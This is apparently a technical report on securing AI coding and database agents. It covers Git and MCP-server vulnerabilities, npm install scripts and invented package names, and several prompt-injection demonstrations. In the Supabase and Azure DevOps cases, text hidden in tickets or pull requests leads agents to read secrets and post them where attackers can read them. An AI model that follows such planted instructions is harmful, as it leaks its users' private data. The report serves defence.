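A flaw in Git itself can also defeat the protection. CVE-2025-48384 concerned submodules, which are repositories included inside other repositories. The folder for each submodule is listed in `.gitmodules`, an ordinary project file, which the attacker writes. dgl.cx's *CVE-2025-48384* (2025) explains that the attack begins with a folder name ending in a carriage return, an invisible character that some systems use to end a line.

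1. Git reads the name from `.gitmodules`, including the carriage return, and checks that the path is safe.
2. It copies the name into its own settings but leaves out the quotation marks that protected the last character.
3. When it reads the settings back, it takes the carriage return for part of the line ending and drops it. The path is now different from the one it checked.
4. The attacker has put a symbolic link at the new path, which leads to the submodule's hooks folder. Git writes the submodule's files there, including a script that it runs once the files are in place.

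The fix, released in July 2025, makes Git put quotation marks around any value that contains a carriage return. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-48384* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10 and lists 2.50.1 as the newest fixed version. Dimitrov's *CVE-2025-48384* (2025) reports that CISA had added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities by late August.

The attack requires a system other than Windows and a recursive clone, which also fetches submodules. Git's command line clones recursively only on request, but GitHub Desktop does so by default. A cautious user can clone without submodules, read `.gitmodules`, and then fetch the submodules. The developer of a clone tool for agents can enforce cloning without submodules by leaving recursion out of the tool's arguments and code.

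Git's developers have since fixed a similar flaw. CIRCL, a public vulnerability database, lists it as CVE-2026-111760, published on 16 November 2026. During a recursive clone, an attacker can replace one of Git's own files with a symbolic link to hostile hooks or settings. CISA recorded no exploitation on the day of publication. The attacker has to host the repository on their own server, so a tool that clones only from established code-hosting sites would have been safe from this flaw even before the fix.

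### Settings that act when the folder opens

Coding agents also keep project settings in ordinary files, which Git copies unchanged. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), based on research for Check Point, reports three ways for a cloned repository to act as soon as a developer started Claude Code inside it.

- **Hooks.** Claude Code has hooks of its own, which are commands that it runs at set points in a session. The repository could define one for the start of the session. A dialog asked whether the user trusted the folder, but it did not mention hooks, and the command ran as soon as the user agreed. Anthropic fixed this in August 2025 with a clearer warning.
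- **MCP servers.** The repository could also list MCP servers for Claude Code to start. The improved dialog warned about them, but other settings in the same repository could approve them in advance, and the command ran before the user had time to read the warning. Anthropic fixed this in September.
- **The server address.** A third setting changed the web address to which Claude Code sends its requests. It sent several before the user had answered the dialog, each with the user's API key, so an attacker's server could collect the key. Anthropic fixed this in December.

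The stolen key gave access to the team's files as well as the victim's account balance, because every key in a shared Anthropic workspace can access the files uploaded there. The service doesn't let users download uploaded files, but the researchers got around this by asking Claude to make a copy, which users can download.

The second and third fixes make Claude Code wait for the user to answer the trust question, as it already did before running hooks, so much of the protection now depends on that answer. Datadog Security Labs showed that a trusted project could still run programs before the user had typed a prompt. In OpenAI's Codex, which requires separate approval for hooks, a project could start a program by listing it as an MCP server. In Claude Code, a project could change the list of folders where the system looks for programs, so that Claude Code's automatic Git checks ran a substitute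 program from the repository. A developer who trusts a folder enough to have an agent read it has not necessarily agreed to run its programs.

These cases also involved no tool call to validate, because the model had not yet done anything. If an agent had cloned the repository, the clone would have been the only call to inspect, and it would have looked like any other.

### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

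An agent can also turn an ordinary folder into one that runs code, if its Git tool allows it. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three places where `mcp-server-git`, which lets agents run common Git commands, failed to check an argument. Cyata sells control software for agents.

| Flaw | What the server accepted | What the fix does |
|---|---|---|
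| CVE-2025-68145 | Any repository on the machine, even if the user had limited the server to one | Checks the path against the permitted repository |
| CVE-2025-68143 | Any folder as the place for a new repository | Removes the tool that created repositories |
| CVE-2025-68144 | A Git option in the place of a version's name | Refuses values that start with a hyphen and confirms that the version exists |

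The first is a missing containment check, like those in the filesystem server. OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) confirms that the server never checked the path in a call against the limit the user set at start-up. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), the maintainers deleted the `git_init` tool instead of repairing it because the server is supposed to work only on existing repositories. Before the tool was deleted, an attacker could turn a folder of login keys into a repository and have the agent read its contents through Git.

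In the third flaw, the `git_diff` tool passed its `target` argument directly to Git's command line. Git treats a value that begins with a hyphen as an option, and one of its options writes the result to a file of the caller's choice. An attacker could use it to overwrite any file that the server could write to, usually leaving it empty. A schema could have prevented this with a `pattern` that forbids a leading hyphen. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the fix rejects a leading hyphen and also looks up the value in the repository, which a schema cannot do.

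Cyata says the flaws worked on any configuration. That is true of reading and overwriting files, but running code required a second tool. Cyata first tried to write a Git hook, but a hook needs permission to execute, and neither Anthropic's filesystem server nor the editors' file tools grant that. The team then turned to clean filters, which are commands that Git runs on a file when the user stages it (adds it to the next commit). Git passes the command to the system's shell, so no file needs permission to execute.

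Two files control the filter. `.gitattributes` says which project files it applies to, and a clone copies that file. The command itself is in `.git/config`, which a clone does not copy, so a repository can ask for a filter but can't supply one. Cyata's demonstration filled this gap with the file tool. The agent created a repository in a folder that it could write to, wrote both settings files and a script, and then staged a file. The last call would have looked something like this:

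```json
{
  "name": "git_add",
  "arguments": {
    "repo_path": "/home/ana/shop",
    "files": ["notes.txt"]
  }
}
```

Every argument in this call looks normal, because Ana permitted the repository, the file exists, and programmers routinely stage files. The server also worked correctly, since Git is meant to run the configured filter. The harm comes from text that another tool wrote earlier, which a check on this call would not cover.

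The missing checks and the filter therefore need different remedies. Removing `git_init` stops an attacker from creating a repository in a convenient place, but Ana's shop is already a repository. If the file tool can write inside its `.git` folder, the same sequence should work there with the current Git server, because none of the three fixes addresses filters. Cyata notes that some file-writing routes are stricter now. The direct remedy is to block the agent's file tool from writing to `.git`, as with other files that control what software does. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-68143* suggests running the server in a container that holds only the intended repository, which also limits what a filter can reach.

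Cyata reported the two path problems to Anthropic on 24 June 2025, and the report was closed as informative a day later. Anthropic reopened it after Cyata sent the overwriting and code-execution results in July, accepted it in September, and assigned the three CVE numbers on 17 December. The advisories and Cyata give dates one day apart for the first version with all the fixes, so users should have 2025.12.18 or later. The Hacker News (2026) lists CVE-2025-68144 and CVE-2025-68145 as high severity on an older scoring scale and medium on the newer one.

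### Code that a package runs on installation

Package managers have traditionally run third-party code by design. When a developer or agent installs a JavaScript package, npm also fetches the packages it depends on, directly or indirectly. Each package can include install scripts, which run before, during or after its installation. Legitimate packages use them for jobs such as compiling a part written in another language. A Python package may come as a wheel, which the installer only unpacks, or as source code, which it has to build by running code from the package.

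An install call names a package and perhaps a version, but the script that runs is inside the package. The name and version can be exactly the ones the user wanted. GitHub says many attacks begin when someone takes over the account of a real package's maintainer and publishes a malicious version under the real name. Attackers favour install scripts because the scripts can steal credentials before anyone uses the package. The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default to Stop Supply* (2026) quotes GitHub, which owns npm, calling install scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem".

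The package managers pnpm and npm now block install scripts by default. According to Robert's *For sixteen years, npm install executed arbitrary code shipped by any*, pnpm made this change in January 2025 and npm made it in version 12, in July 2026.

| Default | npm 12 | pnpm 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Install scripts of dependencies | Off until the project approves them | Off until approved, and the installation fails if any are unreviewed |
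| Dependencies from Git or a bare web address | Refused unless allowed | Refused for indirect dependencies |
| Wait before installing a new version | Not among the new defaults | One day |

GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) and InfoQ (2026) describe the two sets of defaults. Older versions of npm still run the scripts, so an agent's exposure depends on the installed version. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) gives a good reason to restrict Git dependencies as well. Such a dependency could include a settings file that replaced the Git program, allowing it to run code even when the user had disabled scripts.

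The new npm default covers only dependencies, so the project's own scripts still run. That is sensible for a developer working on her own project, but it leaves a gap for agents that work on other people's code. If an agent clones a stranger's repository and installs inside it, the stranger's scripts run. The list of approved scripts is also in the repository, in `package.json`, so the stranger may have approved the dependencies' scripts too.

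### Package names that models invent

A package name can also be wrong because the model made it up, as code-writing models sometimes do. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone registers such a name on PyPI, the public registry for Python, or on npm and waits for people to install it. The most often quoted figures come from a study that Spracklen and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the study with the same prompts, about 40,000 programming questions, half from Stack Overflow and half from a language model.

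| | Spracklen and colleagues | Churilov |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 16, released from mid-2023 to mid-2024 | 5, released from October 2025 to March 2026 |
| Code samples | 576,000 | 199,840 |
| Invented share of packages mentioned | 5.2% on average for commercial models, 21.7% for open ones | 3.6% to 5.0%, depending on the model |
| Overlap between models | 81% of invented names came from a single model | All five models invented the same 104 names |

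The best model of 2024 had a rate of 3.59%, so the best rate has barely changed. On this evidence, open models no longer have a high rate, although the repeat study included only one, DeepSeek V3.2. Churilov tested one answer per question in April 2026, and newer models may do better.

It is hard to measure how often models invent package names. Churilov's first versions checked names against lists from 2025, which made newer packages look invented. They also counted correct code as invented when a module's name differed from its package's name. The current version checks every name against the live registries twice, at least twelve hours apart, which lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

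A package name that a model invents does no harm while it is unregistered, because the installer reports an error. Churilov found that people registered about 1% of the invented names within six months. If models suggest those names as often as the rest, roughly 4 in 10,000 package mentions would lead to a package registered later, whether legitimate or malicious. The list of names was accidentally put online with an earlier version of the paper, but people registered those names no faster than the others. At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had once hosted malware that the registries later removed, and someone registered another with malware after the test. An agent that constantly installs packages without a person checking the names is the most likely to encounter malware this way.

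Checking that a package exists no longer protects against an attack once the attacker registers the name. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) used 300 prompts to test models that run on a developer's own computer, and found that half of the suspicious package names already existed on PyPI. These were low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, such as `pil`, the name programmers use in code for an imaging library that they have to install as `pillow`. A second check, a classifier trained on features of the name and its registry entry, caught these lookalikes. The study is small, and a lookalike is not necessarily malicious.

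### Comparing the remedies

The usual remedies depend on whether an attacker has registered an invented package name, an attacker has published a malicious version of a real package, or the agent has cloned a project whose own scripts are malicious.

| Remedy | Invented name | Bad version of a real package | Hostile cloned project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions and hashes | No help on first installation | Stops it until someone updates the pin | No help |
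| Install scripts of dependencies off | Delays the code until something uses the package | Delays the code until something uses the package | No help |
| Internal mirror with reviewed packages only | Stops it | Stops it if the reviewers notice | No help |
| Minimum package age | Stops it only if the name is new | Usually stops it | No help |
| Sandbox without credentials | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

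A hash identifies the exact contents of a package file, so pinning it guarantees that later downloads match the one first accepted. It doesn't show that the first download was safe. If an agent invents a package name and pins whatever it finds under that name, later installs will repeat the mistake. Pins work best when a person decides on new ones and the agent may install only packages that are already pinned.

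Turning off install scripts delays malicious code less with an agent than with a person, because a coding agent typically runs the project's tests right after installing something, and the tests load the package. Still, the agent may install dozens of indirect dependencies that the tests never load, and their scripts no longer run.

An internal mirror is a company's own copy of the packages it permits. It is the only measure in the table that reliably blocks an invented name, because nobody has reviewed a package that doesn't exist. However, the company has to review each package, so a developer who needs a new one has to wait. A mirror that fetches missing packages from the public registry loses this protection. Installers also have to ignore the public registry for the company's own package names, since an outsider can register the same names there.

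A minimum age gives registries time to remove malicious versions. pnpm says that registries remove most versions of this kind within an hour, so waiting a day avoids most of them. InfoQ reports that commenters on the change debated whether a delay would do much to help detection. It would not help if victims had to find the malware, because everyone would wait together, but automated scanners can examine a package without installing it on a real machine. A delay works less well against squatted names, which may go unnoticed for months. It also holds back urgent fixes, so GitHub's update service, Dependabot, waits three days for ordinary updates but does not delay security fixes.

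The sandbox is the only one of the five that helps against a hostile project, and it helps even if no one recognizes the danger. GitHub says the most effective step against these attacks is removing long-lived credentials from automated build systems, because the malware uses stolen credentials to publish itself in more packages. For an agent, that means cloning and installing in a container that holds no login keys, cloud passwords or publishing tokens and can connect only to the registry. The code can still change the project's files inside the container, and those changes take effect on the developer's own machine if she copies the files out and runs them without reading them.

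## A valid database query that reads the wrong rows

Cloning into a container without credentials works because an agent seldom needs credentials to build code. But an agent that answers questions from a company's database needs a login, and that login's permissions determine how much a planted instruction can reach. In July 2025, the AI security company General Analysis demonstrated this with Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL (Postgres) databases. Every query in the demonstration was valid, and the agent's login had permission to run it.

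### The support-ticket demonstration

The demonstration assumes a company that keeps its support tickets in a Supabase database. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, a blog post from a company that sells access gateways, sets out the three database roles:

- A customer writes through a public form, under a role that can only create that customer's own tickets and messages.
- A support employee has a role that can read and answer tickets but has no rights to sensitive tables.
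- A developer uses Cursor, whose agent connects through Supabase's MCP server as `service_role`. This role can run any SQL, the standard language for querying databases, on any table.

Row-level security, a Postgres feature, keeps the customer within those limits. It attaches a condition to a table, and the database leaves out every row that fails the condition. Supabase exempts `service_role` from row-level security by design.

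The attacker filed a ticket containing text addressed to Cursor's agent. According to General Analysis, quoted in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025), the text contained instructions to read a private table called `integration_tokens` and add its contents to the ticket. Nothing happened until the developer asked the agent to show the latest tickets.

| Step | What it did | Why the database accepted it |
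|---|---|---|
| Read the database's structure | Showed the agent which tables exist | Developers' tools need this to write any query |
| Select the newest ticket's messages | Answered the developer, and brought the attacker's text into the model's context | The role may read every table |
| Select every row of `integration_tokens` | Brought the secret tokens into the context | The role may read every table |
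| Insert a row into `support_messages` | Copied the tokens into the ticket thread | The role may write, and a message can hold any text |

The attacker then refreshed the ticket page and read the tokens. Only the last two steps went beyond the developer's request, and the database had no record of that request. The support employee's role would have stopped the theft at the third step, so the attack depended on someone with more access opening the ticket.

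### Supabase's reply

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), published on 16 September, accepts that any agent connected to live data without extra safeguards may leak it. The company said nobody had reported a customer losing data through its MCP server. It also denied that the server bypasses row-level security, which it said remains fully enforced, but conceded that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. Both statements are technically correct, because Postgres enforces row-level security only on roles that are subject to it, and `service_role` is not. Row-level security therefore did not prevent the tokens from appearing in a ticket.

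Supabase had already tried to stop the model from following commands found in the data. It wrapped query results in warnings against doing so, tested the wrapping on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it. Its main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the live records of real customers. Using a test copy instead removes the danger if the copy contains no real records, but Supabase acknowledges that many people who build apps with AI work directly on the production database.

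Supabase recommends running its server in read-only mode and limiting it to one project. Both settings are parameters in the server's web address. Supabase's setup pages fill them in, but someone who copies the bare address gets write access to every project in the account. When the company launched a hosted version in October 2025, users still had to grant an agent all permissions or none (Supabase, 2025).

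In August 2026, Supabase (2026) introduced a narrower arrangement for companies on its larger plans that manage logins through Okta. Each query from Claude now runs with the role and permissions of the signed-in employee, so a junior employee's agent can't act with an owner's powers. This would not have changed the demonstration if the developer's own role had full access.

Supabase also advises users to review each tool call before accepting it, but warns that they will tire of doing so and that an attacker may push the important part off the screen. A developer who had asked for the latest ticket might well notice a request to read a table of tokens, but would find it much harder to notice a request to read the wrong customer's record.

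### Why a string parameter delegates the whole language

The tool in the demonstration, `execute_sql`, runs whatever SQL it receives. The tool of the same name in the MCP specification also takes the `query` as a plain string.

With an email tool, the developer decides the action and the model supplies the details. With a tool that takes a SQL string, the model also chooses the action. Its query can read, change or delete records, alter tables, grant permissions or change connection settings. Because the schema accepts any string, the model can do anything the database login can do.

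Web developers have long tried to prevent SQL injection, in which text that a user types into a form becomes part of a database command. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) points out that a traditional application would never run arbitrary SQL from a user, and that the standard remedy lets the user control only certain values in a fixed command. Agents often need more open-ended queries because the developer can't predict every question.

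The attacker doesn't have to know SQL either. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes a chatbot whose database login could run any statement on every table. An outside visitor could give it a plain-language instruction, which the model translated into SQL and the software around it executed. Scanning incoming text for fragments that look like SQL, as Pomerium suggests, would miss such an instruction.

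### What a syntax-tree check adds

A better approach is to check the query that the model wrote. A parser converts it into a syntax tree, which records the kind of statement, the columns, the tables and the conditions. Ordinary code can then apply rules to the tree before the database runs the query.

- **Exactly one statement.** This refuses stacked statements, which are several commands in one string.
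- **Reads only.** The statement must be a `SELECT`, with no write nested inside it. Postgres allows such nesting, so looking at the first word is not enough.
- **No unions.** A `UNION` appends the rows of one query to those of another, which could add tokens to a list of tickets.
- **Permitted tables only.** Joins and subqueries can also reach other tables, so refusing unions does not replace this rule.

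The rule on stacked statements would have prevented a flaw in Anthropic's reference Postgres MCP server. The server ran the model's query inside a read-only transaction, in which Postgres refuses any write, but it accepted several statements at once. Datadog Security Labs found that a query could end the transaction with its first statement and delete every table with its second.

A database user with few privileges would have prevented the deletion, but not all damage. The server reused connections between calls, so a stacked statement could set a one-millisecond time limit that made other people's queries fail. Anthropic fixed its code in May 2025 and archived the project the same day without releasing the fix to npm. In August, people were still downloading the flawed package about 21,000 times a week.

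A list of forbidden statements is less reliable than a rule that permits only `SELECT`. *AgentNLQ* (2026) describes an agent that turns questions into SQL and blocks nine kinds of statement, including `insert`, `delete` and `drop`. The list omits statements that end a transaction or change a connection's settings, the two kinds that made the time-limit attack possible. A `SELECT` can also call a function that writes data, and the tree shows only the function's name, so the checker also needs a list of permitted functions.

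Even a perfect checker, whatever share of test attacks it blocks, can't determine which customer a query should be about. Suppose that Ana's shop has received a ticket from customer 1042, and compare these two queries:

```sql
SELECT name, email, plan FROM customers WHERE id = 1042;
SELECT name, email, plan FROM customers WHERE id = 1043;
```

Both queries are single reads of the same three columns in the same permitted table, and their syntax trees differ only in one number, so any rule about structure must accept both or refuse both. A rule that permitted only 1042 could separate them, but it would have to take that number from the ticket, because nothing in the query shows that 1042 is correct.

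Checks on a user's role often have the same limit. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tests a design in which one model writes the query and a second model decides whether it touches any table or column that the user's role may not see. A support employee's role normally has access to the whole `customers` table, so both queries would pass. WorkOS's *Securing agentic apps* (2026) describes a larger case, in which an agent with read permission runs a query whose condition is always true and receives every customer's record.

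A check of the query's syntax tree can reject conditions that are obviously always true, but conditions that happen to be true of every row, such as an identifier greater than zero, are harder to list. A strict checker could require each query to name one identifier, which would limit a call to one customer but would not ensure that it is the right one.

### How many rows each layer leaves reachable

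Suppose Ana's `customers` table has 50,000 rows, one per customer, and an agent is helping Omar, a support employee responsible for 400 customers, answer the ticket from customer 1042. The task requires one row, but the ticket contains planted text meant to make the agent read as many other rows as possible. The table of layers shows the effect of each layer alone, with nothing else limiting the agent.

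| Layer | Rows one call can return | Rows reachable over many calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full rights, any SQL | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Syntax-tree check | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| View without sensitive columns | 50,000, with fewer columns | 50,000, with fewer columns |
| Limit of 50 rows per call | 50 | 50,000, after 1,000 calls |
| Row-level security, running as Omar | 400 | 400 |
| Row-level security, running as customer 1042 | 1 | 1 |
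| Prepared query, model supplies the identifier | 1 | 50,000, after 50,000 calls |
| Prepared query, software supplies the identifier | 1 | 1 |

**Running as the end user** means that the agent connects with the rights of the person it is helping. It achieves little in this table without row-level security, because Omar's role may read the whole of `customers`. The two work together. If a column called `handler` stores the database login of the employee responsible for each customer, Ana can write:

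```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY assigned_customers ON customers
  FOR SELECT
  USING (handler = current_user);
```

Postgres now applies the condition to every query that Omar's login runs, however the model phrases it. A query with an always-true filter returns only 400 rows, and a query for customer 1043 returns nothing unless Omar is responsible for that customer. The policy doesn't apply to superusers, roles that Postgres exempts, or, normally, the table's owner. An agent that connects as any of these can read all 50,000 rows.

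Running as customer 1042 gives a tighter limit and suits a chatbot that customers use themselves. But few applications create 50,000 database logins. They usually share one login and record the current customer's number in a connection setting, which the policy reads. A model that can write its own SQL may be able to change that setting, even from inside a `SELECT`, and gain another customer's access. Such a policy therefore needs either a syntax check that rejects functions for changing settings, or fixed queries so that the model doesn't write SQL.

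**A view** is a stored query that other queries can use like a table. Ana could create one with each customer's name and plan but not the email address or payment details, and let the agent's login read only the view. Attackers could still read 50,000 rows, but the data would be less useful to them. By default, Postgres reads the underlying table with the rights of the view's owner, so a view can accidentally bypass row-level security. In version 15 and later, developers can make a view use the caller's rights instead.

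**Row limits** mostly exist for reasons other than security. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) caps results at 50 rows by default to avoid running out of memory, and shows the model only three rows while it checks its own query. The smaller limit also helps security, since a model can't leak rows it hasn't seen. But an agent can page through the table 50 rows at a time, or write a query that joins thousands of names into one value in a single row. To prevent the second, the syntax check would have to refuse functions that combine rows, which would also rule out some useful summaries.

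A limit on the number of calls is therefore also necessary. With a limit of 20 calls and 50 ordinary rows per call, an attacker can read at most 1,000 customers' rows, or 2% of the table. Surapani and colleagues list bounds on aggregation among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

**A prepared query** fixes everything except the values. The database parses the statement first and receives the identifier separately, so the identifier can't become part of the command:

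```sql
PREPARE customer_by_id (int) AS
  SELECT name, email, plan
  FROM customers
  WHERE id = $1;
```

The repaired version of Anthropic's Postgres server also uses a prepared statement, but only to prevent stacked queries. It sends the model's entire query as one prepared statement, which can't contain several commands. The model still writes the query and can read the whole table.

With `customer_by_id`, the model can only choose a number, but planted text can make it choose 1043 and then every other number in turn. In the last row of the table, the software instead takes the identifier from the logged-in account that filed the ticket, so an attacker who plants instructions in a ticket can obtain only their own record. But Omar then can't use the agent for a ticket about someone else's account, and nobody can use this tool to count the customers who changed plan last month.

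The layers also work together. If Omar's agent uses the prepared query under his own login, with row-level security on, planted text can make it read data on at most 400 customers, one per call. That is a reasonable compromise when the software can't know in advance which customer a task concerns. Ana could offer a separate statistics tool that returns only totals, and keep free-form SQL for a test copy of the database.

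### Why read-only mode does not stop a leak

Read-only mode would have blocked the last step of the General Analysis demonstration, the insertion into the ticket thread, which is how the data got out. Willison says such attacks need access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Supabase's server provided all three by itself, because the agent could write to a table that the customer could read.

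Read-only mode does not stop the third step, because it still lets the agent read the tokens. Once they are in the model's context, any other tool that sends or stores text can carry them, including tools that never touch the database. A single web address can hold about 30 tokens of 50 characters each. If the agent answers customers directly, its reply can leak the tokens without another tool. Supabase still calls prompt injection the "number one concern" in read-only mode.

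The protection that read-only mode provides also depends on how the developer enforces it. Supabase runs queries as a Postgres user without write rights, so a query can't gain write access by ending a transaction. *SQL Query Engine* sets the connection to read-only in the database driver and calls this a hard boundary. Given the flaw in Anthropic's server, it would be prudent to test whether a stacked statement can end a transaction in *SQL Query Engine* too.

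Another approach keeps the attacker's text away from a model that can reach secrets. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) treats prompt injection as a data flow problem and proposes controlling which query results may enter a prompt. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) applies a similar idea to an agent that writes SQL and then analyses the results. The model writes the query, and ordinary software runs it and passes the results to analysis code. No model sees the results, so text planted in the database cannot influence one.

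In the demonstration, the software would have displayed the ticket to the developer, who could read it but could not ask the agent to summarize it. The agent also couldn't use the results of one query to write the next.

Tansive, an early-stage system for enforcing policies on agents' tool calls, divides access by role instead. The role that may read the tokens can't read tables that contain customers' text. An agent in that role never sees the planted ticket, so it can't follow the ticket's instructions to read the tokens. This split protects the company's secrets but doesn't protect customers from one another, because a role that answers tickets has to read customers' text and usually needs their records too.

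## A series of permitted calls that together leak data

In the Supabase demonstration, the agent's login allowed it to read the tokens and to write in the ticket thread, and it leaked the tokens by doing one after the other. Checking each call separately can't catch this. In July 2026, Manifold Security published a longer chain of the same kind, in which an agent reviewing code copied a confidential page out of a project that the attacker couldn't access.

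### From a code review to a confidential page

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing the work around it. A company divides it into projects and gives each employee access to some of them. Each project has its own repositories, wiki pages and pipelines (automated jobs that build or test code). Microsoft's official MCP server lets an agent use all of these with the permissions of the person it works for.

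The attacker in Manifold's demonstration is a contributor to one project. As The Hacker News describes it, the contributor opens an ordinary-looking pull request, which is a proposed change that a colleague has to review. The description includes an HTML comment, a kind of text that web pages don't display. A reviewer who reads the description in a browser notices nothing, but the server passes the full text to the agent. When the reviewer asks the agent to review the change, it makes these calls:

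| Call | Why it passes a schema check | Why it passes a permission check | What neither check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the pull request | The identifier is well formed | The reviewer may read the project | The description holds instructions that the reviewer can't see |
| Start a pipeline in another project | The project and pipeline exist | The reviewer may run it | The review concerns a different project |
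| Read a confidential wiki page | The page exists | The reviewer may read it | Nobody asked for the page, and the contributor may not read it |
| Post a comment on the pull request | A comment can hold any text | The reviewer may comment | The text is the confidential page, and the contributor can read comments |

The contributor then reads the page in the comment thread. The last two calls are enough to cause the leak. The pipeline run shows that the hidden text could also start work in a project where the contributor has no rights. Manifold says the same method reaches source code, secrets and work items. It considers the gain in access normal, since reviewers are often more senior than the people whose changes they review. According to eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, the attacker needs access to only one project.

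Microsoft had already given this server a defence called spotlighting, which wraps outside text in markers so that the model can tell data from instructions. Manifold found that the tools returning wiki pages and build logs add the markers, but the tool returning a pull request does not. The attacker's text in this chain was in a pull request, so it reached the model without markers.

Adding the missing wrapper would be sensible but might not have stopped the attack. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) re-scored published AgentDojo runs of an OpenAI model from May 2024 and found that spotlighting lowered the attack success rate only from 45.7% to 40.2%. Newer models may follow the wrapper's markers better, but this defence still depends on the model's judgement.

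### What the demonstration needed

Four conditions had to hold together:

- The attacker could write the text of a pull request.
- Someone's workflow gave that text to an agent.
- The reviewer had access that the attacker lacked.
- The agent could run tools without asking.

Manifold tested with automatic approval switched on. With it off, the reviewer would have had to approve a pipeline run in an unrelated project, which would look odd during a review. The final comment would be easier to approve because reviewers expect comments, although its text would look wrong to anyone who read it. Manifold also expects teams to automate reviews, so that a new pull request starts the agent and no one is there to approve its calls.

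The team used a local build of version 2.7.0 and got the same result with two agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. It tested only the server that runs on the user's own machine, but told The Hacker News that the fault is in the server's code and not in the connection, which would expose Microsoft's hosted version too.

Microsoft thanked Manifold and called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk", but did not say whether it would change the code. It said that the attacker needs write access to a project and that a second user has to run an AI tool on the text. Both points are correct, but normal code review meets both conditions. Microsoft also advised customers to limit access to projects and to review proposed changes before asking an AI tool to act on them. Limiting access would help, but reviewing changes in the web interface will not reveal the hidden comment.

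As of 21 July, Microsoft had not released a fix, and the latest version was 2.8.0, from 24 June. The Hacker News found no CVE number and no public report of anyone using the technique outside Manifold's tests. On 5 August, Hellem (2026), the product manager for Azure DevOps, wrote that Microsoft had recently consolidated the local server's tools to match the hosted ones, and recommended the hosted server wherever possible. The consolidation may have changed how the local server returns pull requests, so a team on a later version should test whether descriptions still arrive without markers.

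### A year after the GitHub demonstration

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the same kind of chain on GitHub's MCP server. An attacker files an issue (a bug report or request) containing planted instructions in a public repository. The user's agent reads the issue, follows the instructions to read one of the user's private repositories, and copies what it finds into a public pull request. The server was already popular, with about 14,000 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark), according to Securing Intelligence's *Exploiting the Model Context Protocol* (2025).

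In July 2026, the agent still had all of its user's permissions, read strangers' text in the same context as private data, and could write where the strangers would see it. The Azure DevOps server had a guard against planted text, but its developers had to add it to each tool separately and missed one.

The agents had also become easier to trigger. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) describes a flaw in Codespaces, GitHub's online coding environment. When a developer opened a codespace from an issue, GitHub's assistant Copilot automatically received the issue's text as a prompt. Text hidden in the issue could make Copilot check out a pull request containing a symbolic link to an internal file, read the access token in that file, and send it out through a JSON file that referenced a schema on the attacker's server. Microsoft has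 patched the flaw.

Microsoft (2026) found that by June 2026 an actor outside the research community was planting HTML comments in issues on a copy of a major open-source documentation project. An AI bot there handled every new issue by itself and could search the repository, read its files and open pull requests. Microsoft believes the actor was using the copy to test which texts work.

### The lethal trifecta

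In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gives that name to the combination that the Supabase server supplied by itself: private data, text that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate externally. Checking for all three is a simple test for any set of tools. Willison cites GitHub's server as another single product that supplies them all.

The Azure DevOps case also fits, but only if "outward" means to anyone not permitted to read the data, including a colleague. The stolen page stayed within the company's Azure DevOps account, moving from a project the contributor could not read to one the contributor could. A firewall or a list of permitted domains would not have detected this, because the agent contacted only Microsoft.

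Willison concludes that users who combine tools themselves have to avoid the combination. He distrusts products that claim to catch, for example, 95% of attacks. This distrust is reasonable, because if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Each of the three conditions could have been removed from the review, at different costs:

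- **Private data.** The agent could use an access token limited to the project under review. This costs little, except where a review depends on another project, such as a shared library.
- **Untrusted text.** The agent could ignore the description, but the code under review also comes from the contributor and can contain comments.
- **Outward communication.** The agent could give its review to the reviewer, who would post it. This costs a step for each review and rules out full automation.

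The Hacker News recommends the limited token, and also keeping pipeline runs, wiki reads and comment posting out of a review agent's tools.

The test works on a set of tools before anyone uses them, so it can't distinguish a normal session from a hijacked one. Many useful agents that fail it run every day without incident. The test also covers only leaks. The pipeline run needed no outward channel to do harm, and a chain of calls can destroy data without sending any of it out.

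### Chains requested by the user

Li, He and colleagues (2025) studied such chains systematically in *STAC*. In their example, a user asks an agent to compress a patent application into a ZIP file, then delete the original as a duplicate, then delete all ZIP files to save space. Each request sounds reasonable, but the last destroys the only remaining copy.

The researchers built 483 cases of two to six calls in simulated banking, travel, office and other settings. One language model plans a chain in which only the last call does harm, and another component runs each call to confirm that it works. A different model then writes innocent requests that would lead to the early calls. The agent under test starts with this conversation in its history, as if it had already made those calls. An automated attacker then has up to three turns to get it to make the last call, rewording the request if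 the agent refuses.

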